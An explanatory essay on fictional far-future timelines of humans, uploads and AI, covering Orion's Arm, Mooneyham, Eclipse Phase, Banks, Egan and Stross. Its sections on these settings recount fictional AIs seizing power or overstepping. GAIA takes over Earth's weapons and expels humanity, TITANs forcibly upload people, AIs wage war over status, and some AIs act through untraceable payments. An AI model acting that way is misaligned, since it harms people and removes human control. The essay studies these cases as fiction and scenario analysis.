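# Fictional far-future timelines of humans, uploads and AI, and their use in thinking about the long run

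## What is a fictional far-future timeline?

A fictional far-future timeline is an invented history of the centuries or millennia to come, written as a series of dated entries. One example is the *Technology Timeline* of Orion's Arm, a science-fiction world that volunteers have built online. In its entry for 2405, the Earth Council, formerly the United Nations, bans "destructive uploading", which means copying a person's mind into a computer by a method that destroys the brain. No method yet leaves the brain intact. Existing copies gain full legal rights, first in New Zealand and then in most of Earth's states, and destructive uploading becomes widespread away from Earth.

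Later entries follow from this one. In the next century some people use uploading to live on after their bodies fail, but the ban, the cost and technical faults keep the practice rare. About seven hundred years after the ban, a federation of humans and AIs approves a non-destructive method for public use, and copying becomes common.

These links between one event and the next make the text a future history, which is fiction that presents invented future events as a connected historical process in which societies change over time. A novel merely set in 2405 is not a future history in this strict sense, and neither is alternate history, in which the writer changes something in the past. A far-future timeline is a future history that is divided into dated eras and covers centuries or more. Orion's Arm's *Historical Timeline*, for example, runs past the year 10,000 of a calendar that starts with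 the Moon landing of 1969. Writers call the work behind such a text worldbuilding, which means working out the technology, economy, institutions and history of an invented world so that they fit together.

### Humans, cyborgs, uploads and inorganic intelligences

Baseline humans are people without major genetic or machine enhancement. A cyborg is a person whose body or brain is partly machine. In Orion's Arm, the first successful cyborg is Ruth Duorkin, a woman in the 2070s who depends on an advanced mobile life-support system. An upload is a mind made by copying the structure of a particular human brain into a computer. An inorganic intelligence is a mind built from non-living materials and not copied from a human brain. Present-day AIs, if they count as minds at all, are inorganic intelligences.

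A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether an upload or an AI. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of uploads, calls them "ems", short for brain emulations. Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* includes his description of how to make one. Researchers first scan a person's brain in high spatial and chemical resolution. They then build a mathematical model of how each type of brain cell changes its internal state and sends out signals in response to incoming signals. Finally, they combine the cell models into a working model of the whole brain.

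Uploads and trained AIs are easy to confuse because both can run on the same hardware and hold similar conversations, but they are made differently. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains the difference by comparing two ways to get an old program onto a new computer. One is to watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves the same way. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine act like the old one, and run the original program on it. Hanson's uploads, which he calls ems, are like the second. Training an AI on human text is closer to the first, because engineers adjust the numbers inside a network until its output fits the patterns in the text, without looking inside a brain.

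*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction using definitions from 2008 work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. It is an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal chain of causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The paper gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, too little to determine what that brain was like. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would most likely make one up, while a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

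Some fictional "uploads" do not meet this standard. In Orion's Arm, "evocations" become popular in 2220 as a primitive form of uploading, but their makers build them from external data about a person, so they are simulations, much like the model of the diarist.

The word "destructive" in the 2405 entry also reflects present laboratory practice. To map a brain's wiring, scientists take the brain of a dead animal, preserve it chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section. Computers then trace the nerve cells from section to section, and people correct the errors. Researchers have mapped the whole brain of the adult fruit fly more than once. Recording what the cells do while the animal is alive is harder. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, no team had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail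 to pick out each cell's individual signals. Experts also disagreed about which biological details an emulation would need to include.

### A short history of the form

In the *Far Future* entry of the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the science-fiction writers Brian Stableford and David Langford borrow the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak's distinction between two kinds of images of the future. In "prophecy", the writer is concerned with the present and warns where current actions will lead. Images of "destiny" are about the ultimate future, and present concerns are usually irrelevant to them. People have long imagined the end of the world, but scientific images of destiny only became possible in the nineteenth century. Writers needed geology, which Charles Lyell popularised from 1830, to know how much time there was, and the theory of evolution to imagine how living things might change in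 it.

H. G. Wells used both in *The Time Machine* (1895), in which humanity has split into two species and the Earth eventually grows cold and dark. Following the science of the day, writers assumed that the Sun burned like a fire and would go out comparatively soon. However, Wells's traveller visits only a few points in time, and the book has no continuous history connecting them.

Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows humanity from the aftermath of the First World War to its extinction. The narrator is one of the last humans, speaking through the brain of a twentieth-century author. The story covers two billion years and eighteen human species, with hardly any individual characters. De Abaitua, in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, describes the plot as a causal chain of civilisations rising and falling. Since no reader can keep such spans in mind, Stapledon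 added five time-scale diagrams. The early chapters go through European wars one at a time, while later ones cross enormous periods in a few pages, so that, as the narrator warns, long ages of stagnation can look like a rush of disasters. Stableford and Langford regard the book as by far the most outstanding case of a novel that joins Polak's two kinds of image in one coherent history.

A different model came from American magazines. Stapledon's book narrates its future history directly, while Robert Heinlein used one as the shared background for separate stories and kept a chart of where each belonged. The editor John W. Campbell printed an early version of the chart in *Astounding* in February 1941. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Future Histories* entry, he seems to have coined the term "future history" in the same issue, though other researchers have since found the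 phrase in a 1937 letter to a rival magazine.

Stableford and Langford's *The Third Millennium* (1985) is similar to Stapledon's work but smaller in scale. It covers the years 2000 to 3000 in the form of an illustrated history textbook from the year 3000. Its future includes artificial intelligence, fusion power, slower-than-light starships, and humans engineered to live in the cold, in weightlessness or under water. Stableford later set a series of novels in revised versions of this future, using the textbook as Heinlein had used his chart.

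The web then let writers keep changing a timeline after publishing it. Mooneyham revised *An Illustrated Speculative Timeline of Future Technology and Social Change* (copyright 1993 to 2002) when readers suggested corrections, and invited other writers to set their own fiction in it. Orion's Arm went further and let many people write the timeline itself. Another site, Future Timeline, starts with the climate and resource problems of this century and ends with a "post-biological" humanity spreading through space.

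### Three things an entry can claim

Mooneyham divided the work into a cautious "Timeline", which holds material the author thought the science could support, and a companion called "Perspectives", which holds riskier speculation and outright fiction. Everything after the year 2600 is in "Perspectives", because Mooneyham judged that nobody near the year 2000 knew enough to support such detail. Most timelines have no such division. Orion's Arm's list of technologies presents Intel's first microprocessor (1971) and the first AI of roughly human ability (2059) in the same format and flat tone, and readers have to decide what sort of claim each entry makes. There are at least three possibilities, which the 2405 ban on destructive uploading can illustrate.

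Read as "this will happen", the entry is a prediction that around 2405 a world council will ban destructive uploading, and that New Zealand will have been the first to give uploads full rights. Every detail is part of the prediction, including the date, so it fails if the year passes with no such law.

If we read the entry as "this could happen", its authors need only believe that nothing rules it out. A brain scan might kill the patient, a government might object, and people who want the procedure might go elsewhere. The date hardly matters on this reading, and 2305 would do as well. To refute the entry, a critic has to show that part of the story is impossible or that its parts contradict one another. Stapledon wanted *Last and First Men* to be read this way. In the preface he calls the book a work of fiction and hopes that it will seem a possible future, "or at least not wholly impossible".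 He thought prophecy was futile except in the simplest matters, and that a writer could only pick one thread from a tangle of equally valid possibilities.

The remaining reading is "if A, then probably B". Suppose A is a world in which uploading works but kills the body, many people want it, and settlements off the Earth make their own laws, and B is that a ban on Earth moves the practice into space. The claim may be true even if A never happens. If someone gives A a 1 per cent chance, and B an 80 per cent chance given A, the conditional claim is fairly strong, but the probability of A and B together is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 per cent. A critic of the conditional claim would have to accept A and argue that something other than B would follow, for example that the settlements would copy Earth's law to keep trading with it.

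*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) works in this third way throughout. Its main method is to assume that brain emulations are cheap to make, then repeatedly apply standard science to predict the details of a world that contains them. Still, not every reader finds it obvious how to take the result, and Horgan asked Hanson whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

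Professional futurists make similar distinctions. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts studies by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. FoAM, a network of art and research studios, outlines this scheme, in which the predictive group includes both plain forecasts and "what if" studies. The "if A, then probably B" claim therefore counts as a conditional prediction.

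Börjeson and colleagues use "scenario" for all of these, but the word more commonly has a narrower meaning that excludes forecasts. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that someone can later score. A scenario is a description of one possible course of events that people can test their plans against. It is not a claim about the most likely outcome unless its writers say so. Scenario planning means judging a decision by how it would fare in several scenarios. A plan is a set of actions that a person or organisation intends to take.

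The oil company Shell produces all three and keeps them separate. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) describes three futures for the world's energy system. In "Archipelagos", countries focus on their own security, and warming reaches 2.5°C in 2100. In "Surge", AI transforms the economy. Shell's analysts built both by working forward from plausible assumptions. They built "Horizon" by working backward from the target of holding warming to 1.5°C, and they add that what is technically possible in it may not be plausible. Shell warns investors that none of these scenarios is a forecast or a business plan. For its own operations, it has a three-year plan and a ten-year outlook, which are based on what it can reasonably expect and updated every year. But Shell also reports that its leaders have used scenarios in making decisions for more than fifty years.

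Each of these needs a different test. If a forecast in 2026 gave a 20 per cent chance of a national ban on destructive uploading by 2100, people in 2100 could check whether the ban had happened. With many such forecasts, they could check whether events given a 20 per cent chance happened about a fifth of the time. The Orion's Arm entry would be useful as a scenario if it helped a lawmaker notice that a draft ban did not deal with clinics outside its jurisdiction, even if no such clinic ever opened. The test of a government's plan to pass the ban would be whether the government had the means to carry it out and whether the law achieved its purpose.

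### Long-run trajectories

A timeline's long-run trajectory is the broad course civilisation takes over centuries or longer, leaving aside names, dates and battles. Civilisation may grow, collapse, collapse and recover, or settle into something stable. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) picture a trajectory as a line on a graph, with some measure of civilisation, such as its total population, plotted against time. They add that the line also needs a description in words, since present ideas of population or economic output may not apply to a civilisation very unlike today's.

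"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" distinguishes four classes of trajectory. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. In a technological transformation trajectory, a radical new technology puts it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth into space. One future can belong to several classes: in Orion's Arm, self-replicating machines devastate the solar system in the sixth century of the setting's calendar, and survivors and colonists later spread across the stars. Some trajectories may also involve lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a set of rulers or values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

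Baum and colleagues define human civilisation as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by robots or other beings that humans or their descendants have engineered. They chose this definition to avoid repeatedly asking whether a distant civilisation was still human. Under it, a society of uploads, or of inorganic intelligences that people built, could continue the trajectory of human civilisation even if no baseline humans were left alive.

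## How do the longest timelines get from the present to a world shared by humans, uploads and AI?

A writer whose future includes humans, uploads and AIs has to explain how they came to live side by side and why none has replaced the others. Mooneyham's timeline covers about a thousand years and Orion's Arm about ten thousand. In Mooneyham's, AIs go to war with humans, who have treated them as inferiors, and the treaties that end the war give artificial minds equal rights. In Orion's Arm, superintelligences take control after a technological disaster, and some of them choose to keep large human populations.

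### Mooneyham's war over equal status

Mooneyham wanted to help other people write better science fiction. Glaringly implausible technology or historical sequences spoil a story for many readers, and the timeline was meant as a background without such mistakes. Mooneyham therefore tied many invented entries to real news. One recurring idea is a free public library of obsolete technology, from which people centuries from now can make goods with a nanotechnology "replicator". In the Signposts Timeline (another name for the same work), Mooneyham supports this idea with a 1999 *Boston Globe* column in which the columnist complained that the software company Lotus had abandoned an advanced spreadsheet, and that practical and legal obstacles kept anyone else from using it.

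The openly fictional "Perspectives" covers the centuries after 2600, which cannot be based on news. In it, Mooneyham mostly extended trends and storylines from the earlier entries. Mooneyham wrote that the deep future must give way to "outrageous guesswork", partly because very advanced technology would look like magic. Support for the earlier centuries was uneven too. mssv's *Future stories*, a short blog notice recommending the timeline, called the speculation behind it "often tenuous".

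The causes of the war develop over the three centuries before 2600. At the start, Earth has nine powerful "virtual states", which do not depend on territory, and about 430 ordinary nations. Better virtual reality and widespread wealth make the ordinary nations irrelevant, and by 2600 only a few dozen are left, most of them small and poor. Five major virtual states then hold most of the power and keep regrouping into two or three rival alliances. Their disputes include which beings count as sentient and what rights those beings should have.

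In the Signposts Timeline, most people on Earth in the late 24th century spend nearly all their time in simulations. Citizens earn a cramped but luxurious apartment, clothing, transport and computing by learning and teaching. To earn more, they try to solve problems that the AIs could not. The AIs present each problem as an entertaining scenario, so someone who loves twentieth-century science fiction might work on one as an officer aboard the starship *Enterprise*. Citizens can do this work because they have implants and a large staff of AIs, some with at least human-level intelligence, that search the data and handle the specialist tasks. The timeline compares the citizen to a ship's captain and the AIs to the crew.

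These AIs have lower status than their captains. People think of AIs, and of chimpanzees and dolphins with boosted intelligence, as "child races", and are very reluctant to accept them as peers or give them the newest technology. When powerful artificial bodies become available, part of the human elite uses them, but only one AI does. Fully biological humans are already a minority. Those who refuse enhancement, many for religious or environmental reasons, die much younger than their neighbours and are losing influence.

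In this history, people become digital gradually. Between 2300 and 2600 they add more and more inorganic parts to themselves, and by the end of the period virtual reality has completely replaced physical reality for many of them. The Signposts Timeline also describes virtual citizens who think so fast that tiny delays in communication annoy them, so they keep most of their activities local, and their civilisation splits into factions usually no larger than a single world or colony. People can usually restore the dead from backups. When the war comes, it divides minds by whether their ancestors were biological, so these digital people are on the human side. Both sides have their own virtual worlds.

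The conflict that Mooneyham calls the Peer Proof Wars breaks out in the 27th century. Technology has advanced much faster than social and economic wisdom, and one result is the greatest disaster in human history. The AIs, long unhappy with their place in society, take the opportunity to reorganise civilisation, and the "legacy organics" resist. The war ends in a rough stalemate, after which organics and inorganics mostly go their own ways. Humanity's closest relatives regain control of the region around the old solar system and start to rebuild it, but the peace treaties oblige them to give artificial sentient beings the same rights as biological ones, no matter who built them.

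The treaty that gives AIs equal rights ends the separate existence of many people descended from humans. Before the war a citizen could rely on a crew of AIs, but now citizens have to supply their own subsidiary agents. Small families and groups known as "Unions" can't handle the extra processing, so their members have to merge into single, larger intelligences. People who have kept more of their biology are less likely to have to merge.

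In Mooneyham's outline, human-controlled space by 2851 is a sphere about 35 light years in radius, with a tail about 50 light years long pointing towards the centre of the galaxy. A cold war lasts for several centuries, with occasional clashes along the borders between the two sides' virtual realities. One storyline follows an elderly married couple who left the solar system with 22nd-century equipment. They are racing a wealthy dynasty to the galactic core, while an AI that does not know the war is over tries to kill them. Later the descendants of humanity divide into even more varied forms. The outline has no final ruler, and it ends with stars dying, galaxies colliding and the universe running down.

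### How Orion's Arm began

Orion's Arm started as a plan for a novel or television script. According to the project's *The Early Years*, M. Alan Kazlev and Donna Malcolm Hirsekorn founded a writing group for it on 6 June 2000. Kazlev was tired of space operas in which people have advanced starships but the same bodies, lifespans and societies as today. More realistic technology raised the problem of the Singularity, the idea that superhuman intelligence will transform the world beyond present understanding. If everyone became incomprehensible, there would be no space opera to write. The novelist Vernor Vinge had avoided this problem in *A Fire Upon the Deep* by changing the laws of physics so that no Singularity could happen in the plane of the galaxy.

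Kazlev instead supposed that some minds would become godlike while most of humanity carried on. Kazlev reasoned that the evolution of complex animals had given microbes more places to live rather than making them obsolete. The new minds might regard humans as pets, as vermin or as something to nurture. Kazlev also disliked films in which AIs only want to exterminate people. Coexistence was therefore a premise of the setting before anyone had written its history, partly for literary reasons.

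The group chose several other basic features to make a good story. Three people on the project's mailing list discussed how characters should travel between stars. They rejected warp drive as a cliché and slower-than-light travel as too limiting, and chose a network of wormholes. Kazlev picked the year 10,000 as an arbitrary end date. For the early centuries, the group used two existing fictional settings as models. One was by Anders Sandberg, who joined in late June 2000 and contributed a large amount of material over the next eighteen months. He later co-wrote the 2008 definitions of simulation and emulation.

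In the original plot, aliens destroyed the AI civilisation. As the invented world grew, Kazlev became reluctant to destroy it, and the founders dropped the novel. From 2002 the group made the setting less optimistic by adding more dangerous regions, in order to make it more exciting, according to Orion's Arm.

*The Best of Orion's Arm*, an essay by a long-time reader, calls the project "a wiki without a franchise". The encyclopaedia is itself the main work, unlike those that *Star Wars* fans write about existing films. The essay also claims that two equally careful writers of hard science fiction, the kind that tries to obey known science, will reach more or less the same conclusions if they start with the same physics. The project's early history is evidence against this, at least for the large features. The founders chose its end date, its wormholes and the survival of ordinary humans according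 to what they wanted.

### How contributors add to the history

Orion's Arm was founded on the idea that many people can invent a more diverse world than one person can, however talented, according to its *How to Contribute*. Hundreds of people have now contributed. Its *Significant Historical Events* credits each event to the people who wrote it. The collapse of the solar system's civilisation, for example, is credited to Todd Drashner, and a later war to four people.

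To keep the parts compatible, Orion's Arm has a short list of ground rules:

- Matter cannot travel faster than light.
- Matter and energy are conserved.
- Nobody has found humanoid aliens that evolved on their own.
- Technology changes the nature of social issues.
- Even the most fantastic elements need a logical explanation.

Orion's Arm's *Post material* describes how a new article is added to the site. A first-time author posts an outline on the project's forum and, after discussion, a full draft. The author then waits at least two or three days for criticism, revises the draft, and repeats this until the group agrees the article is ready. Editors add finished articles, usually once a month.

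Authors must support scientific or technical ideas with at least one good reference. They can defend a social or psychological idea with a plausible history that starts from what is already true in the setting. A new law or religion therefore has to fit the setting but needs no real-world evidence. The group doesn't accept an idea just because it is "cool". For example, it would reject a war over territory between armies of giant robots with laser swords, but would probably accept a society with spare factory capacity that votes to build giant robots for a sport.

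Sandberg and Kazlev disagreed early on about revision. Sandberg wanted to keep one original canon and build on it, while Kazlev wanted to go on changing things. They compromised by creating the *Encyclopaedia Galactica*, the collection of articles that now holds most of the setting. Orion's Arm's *Contributing* asks writers to avoid events before 2100, which soon become dated, and invites them to update old entries as the science and the canon change. Orion's Arm's *Forum Culture* says it is good manners to consult an entry's original author first. Contributors keep their copyright but cannot take their work back, a rule that the list of common questions in *Contributing* compares to not being able to pull your bricks out of a shared house once other people's bricks rest on them.

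### Humanity splits into kinds

In Orion's Arm, *130 to 400 AT* covers the Interplanetary Age, from 2100 to 2370. The setting's AT calendar counts years from about 1970. Early in this period, scientists learn to predict how changing a person's genes will alter the body. Companies then sell reversible changes, so people no longer fear being the first to try them. Baseline humans soon live alongside genetically engineered "tweaks", part-animal "splices", and cyborgs who connect directly to computer networks.

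Competition for work adds to the pressure. In the 2120s AI and robots replace people in many jobs that had seemed safe, helping to cause a severe worldwide recession. People who do not want enhancement risk losing the remaining jobs to people who have it. Thirty years later, pirated copies of a patented gene for better memory and intelligence spread, and governments cannot stop them. By about 2200 there are several new human species. In the 2250s a group of merpeople ask the United Nations to treat the oceans as their nation, which makes unmodified humans more prejudiced against them.

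Meanwhile, power moves away from Earth's governments. Space elevators and self-replicating machines make colonies profitable, and money flows to tax havens in orbit. Companies grow stronger, and so do new powers near the Moon, Mars and Jupiter. AIs also have influence, though they prefer informal channels to open control. Some encourage untraceable payments, which make it easier for AIs to act independently. AIs inside large institutions tend to oppose them because they already have their own channels.

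These AIs are few at first, partly because enhanced humans can do much of the same work. In Orion's Arm's *Early AI History and Development*, developers improve them by copying one AI many times, upgrading each copy differently, testing them all, and using the best performers for the next round. The founders of early space colonies are among the main customers.

### The first uploads

Uploads start from a much weaker position than AIs. In Orion's Arm's *Uploading Technology, Early History of*, courts repeatedly rule that evocations, which are imitations of a person built from outside data, are software and not legal persons. In the best-known case, the Californian billionaire Karen Wong deliberately commits a grave environmental crime and then kills herself. She has left control of her investments to an evocation with no data from the time of the crime, and expects to live on through it without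 guilt. The court overturns her will after experts show that evocations have little awareness of their own thinking.

Real uploading begins in the fourth century AT, when companies preserve dead customers' brains, cut them into sections and scan them, hoping that later software will be able to run the data. Around 2370, at the end of the century, several companies and research institutes grow impatient and run the stored minds. The first ones fail completely within seconds. The researchers restart them from fresh copies and learn from each failure. The customers had all signed waivers, but many people regard the work as mass torture and murder. Some of the damaged uploads testify at the convention that bans destructive uploading, and New Zealand offers them virtual care homes.

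In the sixth century AT, surgeons near Jupiter develop a safer method. Over several weeks, a robot replaces the brain's cells layer by layer with artificial parts that do the same job, and technicians can then copy the resulting electronic brain. In a later version, the patient's body goes on living in the ordinary world, and the upload controls it remotely. The number of uploads grows slowly because the procedure is expensive.

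Other entries give a different history. In the Orion's Arm timeline of the Interplanetary Age, someone attempts a gradual upload in the 250s AT, about three centuries earlier. In the project's *Technology Timeline*, destructive uploading becomes widespread away from Earth, but in the article on uploading, only the extremely wealthy use it. The project has had many contributors over more than twenty years, and they have not made every entry agree.

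### Collapse and expulsion from Earth

The main turning point in Orion's Arm's *530 to 900 AT* is a chain of accidents and attacks called the Technocalypse. By about 2500, cheap genetic engineering, nanotechnology and expert software have changed society faster than governments can regulate, and rival powers are skirmishing over resources. In the mid-2530s, a flaw in common rejuvenation treatments kills eight million people. Rioters attack the facilities of the company they blame and release a blight that destroys farms and ecosystems. Mining machines on Mercury then stop following their programming and begin to make as many copies of themselves as they can.

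The next year, malicious software spreads through the solar system. Hijacked factories produce hostile microscopic robots, and engineered diseases weaken people's judgement and self-control. Neighbours fight over supplies, and several factions deploy autonomous weapons and then lose control of them. Billions of people die. Few uploads survive, because the software and nanotechnology they depend on are vulnerable to the same attacks. Some AIs do better and protect isolated colonies, whose people later worship them as gods.

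GAIA, the AI that expels most people from Earth, starts as a defence against these attacks. A military alliance called the Treaty Organisation adopts it as the official standard of protection and outlaws the alternatives. Many regions do not trust GAIA, and the alliance fights them for nearly twenty years. The alliance also comes to rely on GAIA for manufacturing, planning and the economy. By 620 AT (about 2590), GAIA controls every automated weapon on Earth and in Earth orbit. That year it becomes far more intelligent than any other mind in the solar system. It concludes that the alliance, its rivals and the other superintelligences will sooner or later cause another disaster, and it puts the biosphere ahead of them all.

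The following year GAIA gives Earth's inhabitants an ultimatum. A small minority may stay under strict ecological rules, and everyone else must leave or die. Hundreds of millions die resisting or fighting one another. Over about twenty years GAIA moves five and a half billion people into space, and some tens of millions remain on Earth. It expels cyborgs, uploads and independent AIs as well as baseline humans, so the conflict is not between humans and machines. By 628 AT the fate of all life in the solar system depends on superintelligences, called "transapients" in the setting, though few people realise it.

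### The rise of the archailects

In later history, minds reach successive levels of intelligence. Orion's Arm's *The Rise of the Archailects* calls the threshold to each level a "singularity". A mind that crosses one can do things that lesser minds cannot understand. AIs, enhanced humans and mixtures of the two cross the first between 300 and 530 AT. Dietrich, an early case, is believed to include part of a systems designer's uploaded personality.

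The First Federation, a partnership of humans and AIs, eventually emerges from the dark age that follows the expulsion. Its central government becomes slow and bureaucratic, while corporations run by superintelligences keep expanding. Many of these corporate AIs have merged with their companies' uploaded chief executives. They try to become more intelligent by building enormous computers, but fail. According to a theory in the story, each design of mind has an upper limit. In 1593 AT an institute builds an AI that is useless but has a higher limit than earlier designs. This shows that other designs can get further, and in 1618 several AIs cross the second threshold. The Federation's rulers cannot cope with them, just as baseline humans could not cope with the first superintelligences.

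The same thing happens at the third threshold, around 2180 AT, and at the fourth in 2582. Orion's Arm's *Emergence of the AI* defines an archailect as any mind at or above the fourth level, where a single brain may be large enough to need a whole star's energy. The first archailects build safe wormholes for interstellar travel and extend their rule over known space. Some reach a fifth level in the 3900s and a sixth between 6000 and 8000.

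At this level, the difference between an upload and an AI largely disappears. Minds that began as biological people give up their biology, and those that began as AIs discard their original programs. Both end up on similar machinery, though the human-descended minds sometimes get there thousands of years later. Uploads that never reach this level live as ordinary citizens. In 10,400 AT, for instance, the 115 billion inhabitants of Venus's orbit include people who exist only as software.

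The archailects in Orion's Arm do not all treat humans alike. The AIs of some empires decided long ago that humans and other biological beings were irrelevant, and left them behind. The archailects of the older, central region keep a large and successful human population, though people in the story worry about whether such an arrangement could last.

In Orion's Arm's *9999 AT to Present*, the old archailects reign like Olympian gods, and some of their subjects fear that they might reorganise themselves and absorb ordinary minds as a side effect. Most people think the archailects would never do this, but accept that they could. The belief that AIs without ties to humanity are mostly peaceful has also weakened, because a group of these AIs and its followers fought a long interstellar war that ended in 10,591.

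Some baseline humans live on protected worlds. An AI called Eostre took one group to another star in the seventh century AT so that they could live simply off the land. Almost ten thousand years later, Eostre decides to make contact with the wider galaxy but does not want the contact to overwhelm the group, so it sends out one young man with a pocket-sized AI for company. Elsewhere, a group of near-baseline humans spends almost thirteen centuries calculating what happens in an archailect's mind during one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.

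### A shorter case: Eclipse Phase

Eclipse Phase's *Timeline*, the background to a role-playing game, covers only about ninety years, dated from a catastrophe called the Fall. Climate change and automation have ruined many lives, and starving people sign up as indentured workers for companies in space. The first destructive uploads come 20 to 40 years before the Fall. In the last two decades before it, people routinely back up their minds and move into new bodies, and general-purpose AIs appear, with doubtful legal status. Then war breaks out on Earth, and the TITANs, a military system for attacking computer networks, begin to improve themselves. They turn on humanity and upload people by force. The United Nations calls for a mass evacuation, but the TITANs suddenly vanish, taking millions of uploaded minds with them and leaving Earth a wasteland. Ten years later, several blocs compete for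 power, including a corporate-friendly consortium nearer the Sun, a military republic around Jupiter and an alliance of anarchists and others farther out. Uploads belong to human society, since almost anyone may become one, and the TITANs are the common enemy.

### The three timelines compared

| | Mooneyham | Orion's Arm | Eclipse Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | About 1,000 years, then a sketch of the end of the universe | About 10,000 years | About 90 years |
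| First uploads | Gradual move into virtual reality, 2300–2600 | Around 2370, from the scanned brains of the dead | 20 to 40 years before the Fall |
| Main break | The Peer Proof Wars, 27th century | The Technocalypse, from the mid-2530s, and the expulsion from Earth, from about 2590 | The Fall, a two-year catastrophe |
| Rulers at the end | No single ruler | Archailects | Rival blocs of survivors |
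| Position of baseline humans | A minority with shrinking influence even before the war | Kept by some archailects and abandoned by others | Exiles from Earth, like everyone else |

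## What keeps humans alive beside stronger minds in these stories, and would it work?

In Mooneyham's timeline a peace treaty protects the weaker side, and in Orion's Arm baseline humans survive where an archailect chooses to keep them. Other writers explain in more detail why stronger minds would leave weaker ones alone. They describe four mechanisms: the stronger minds are kind, the two groups live apart, the law protects everyone's property, or the weaker minds merge with the stronger ones. Each depends on an assumption about what the stronger minds want or stand to gain, and only some of the writers argue for that assumption.

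### Kind rulers

The Culture is the civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. About thirty trillion people live in it, most of them on huge ring-shaped habitats called Orbitals. AIs called Minds run the habitats and the starships. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks admits that the starships do not need their human crews, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

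These humans have a say in politics, at least formally. Any citizen can call a referendum on any issue, and each human and each machine has one vote. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision. On starships, Banks writes, even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour. The Culture has no laws, so humans cannot take a Mind to court. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, no Mind in the novels ever harms a person, and a Mind appears to stop listening when a citizen asks it to. But the citizen has little means of checking whether it has stopped.

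Banks gives two reasons why the Minds do not take everything for themselves. First, a machine could fill the galaxy with copies of itself, but he thinks any sophisticated AI would find a uniform universe dull because it enjoys discovering things it does not know. Second, housing people takes little matter. Banks estimates that the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people, or 75 trillion in total. The Minds could therefore house everyone in the Culture with less than half the mass of the Earth.

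These are reasons for the Minds to tolerate humans, but in the novels the Minds do far more than that. Banks explains this kindness much less fully and mostly assumes it. Other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history. Banks says these designers aim to give new AIs a wish to live, to experience and to understand, and some enjoyment of existence, but he doesn't include affection for humans among these aims. He thinks it "quite possible" that AIs would agree to help the civilisation that made them, and suggests that designers might be able to write the AIs' software with this in mind.

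The Culture's arrangement could fail in at least two ways. First, each generation of Minds designs the next, so small losses of concern for humans could add up, and the humans would be unable to correct them. Banks accepts that a few AIs turn out antisocial. The Culture offers them a redesign, a smaller role or a restricted exile, but this works only while most Minds remain kind. Second, the Minds might find a better use for the matter that people live on.

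### Living apart

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) opens in the late thirtieth century, when humanity has split into three groups. "Citizens" are software minds living in "polises", communities that run on well-protected computers. Some citizens descend from uploaded people, and others began as software. "Gleisners" are also software, but they live in robot bodies because they value contact with the physical world. Most have moved into space. "Fleshers" are biological humans, many of them heavily engineered, who remain on Earth.

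The groups live in peace mainly because they want different things. A polis needs little hardware or energy, and its citizens spend their time on mathematics, art and invented landscapes. They think hundreds of times faster than fleshers, so conversation between the two is tedious. Citizens could copy themselves without limit and take over the Earth's surface to run the copies, but they do not want to. Egan makes this restraint believable as part of their culture, but he does not show what would happen if one polis gave it up.

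The novel shows another weakness of separation. In 2996 two neutron stars collide close enough for the radiation to wreck the Earth's biosphere. Two citizens borrow robot bodies to warn the fleshers and offer to upload anyone who wants it. Many fleshers do not believe the warning, and some suspect a trick to get them into the polises. Centuries of living apart have left them without the science to check the warning or enough trust to accept it.

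In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), assembled from stories he wrote between 1998 and 2003, the stronger minds want a great deal of matter, and humans have to leave. The change takes most of a century. It starts with clever software agents, uploaded lobsters and teenagers with computers wired to their brains. By the 2050s, self-aware corporations have displaced humans from control of the economy. Machines break up Mercury, then Venus, and turn them into computers orbiting the Sun. A new system for allocating resources, Economics 2.0, replaces capitalism, and nobody can fully take part in it without surgery that makes their mind less human.

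Refugees settle in cities that hang from giant balloons in Saturn's atmosphere. Food, housing and power are free, and most diseases are curable. The settlers are very rich by earlier standards but poor compared with their neighbours. One of the superhuman intelligences runs their city because it likes the company of human-level minds, so even here the humans partly depend on a kind ruler. The descendants of the corporations and uploads, whom the humans call the Vile Offspring, prepare to dismantle the Earth. One gram of matter in their computers can run through all of a person's possible life experiences in a few minutes, so leaving a planet to a few billion humans means giving up far more than it does for Banks's Minds, who have no such use for it. In the last chapter humans live around a brown dwarf, a dim object too small to become a star.

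*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the novel to people who expect AI to improve gradually while a balance of power keeps anyone from taking over. It argues that they usually picture only the early years, when the world is still recognisable, whereas Stross followed the same assumptions through to superintelligence. The post calls the result about as optimistic as such a future can coherently be, unless someone builds a friendly AI strong enough to set permanent safeguards. Even so, humans in the novel end up as refugees, and the post doubts that so many of them would survive. A single group of posthumans that wanted all available matter would threaten the brown dwarf too.

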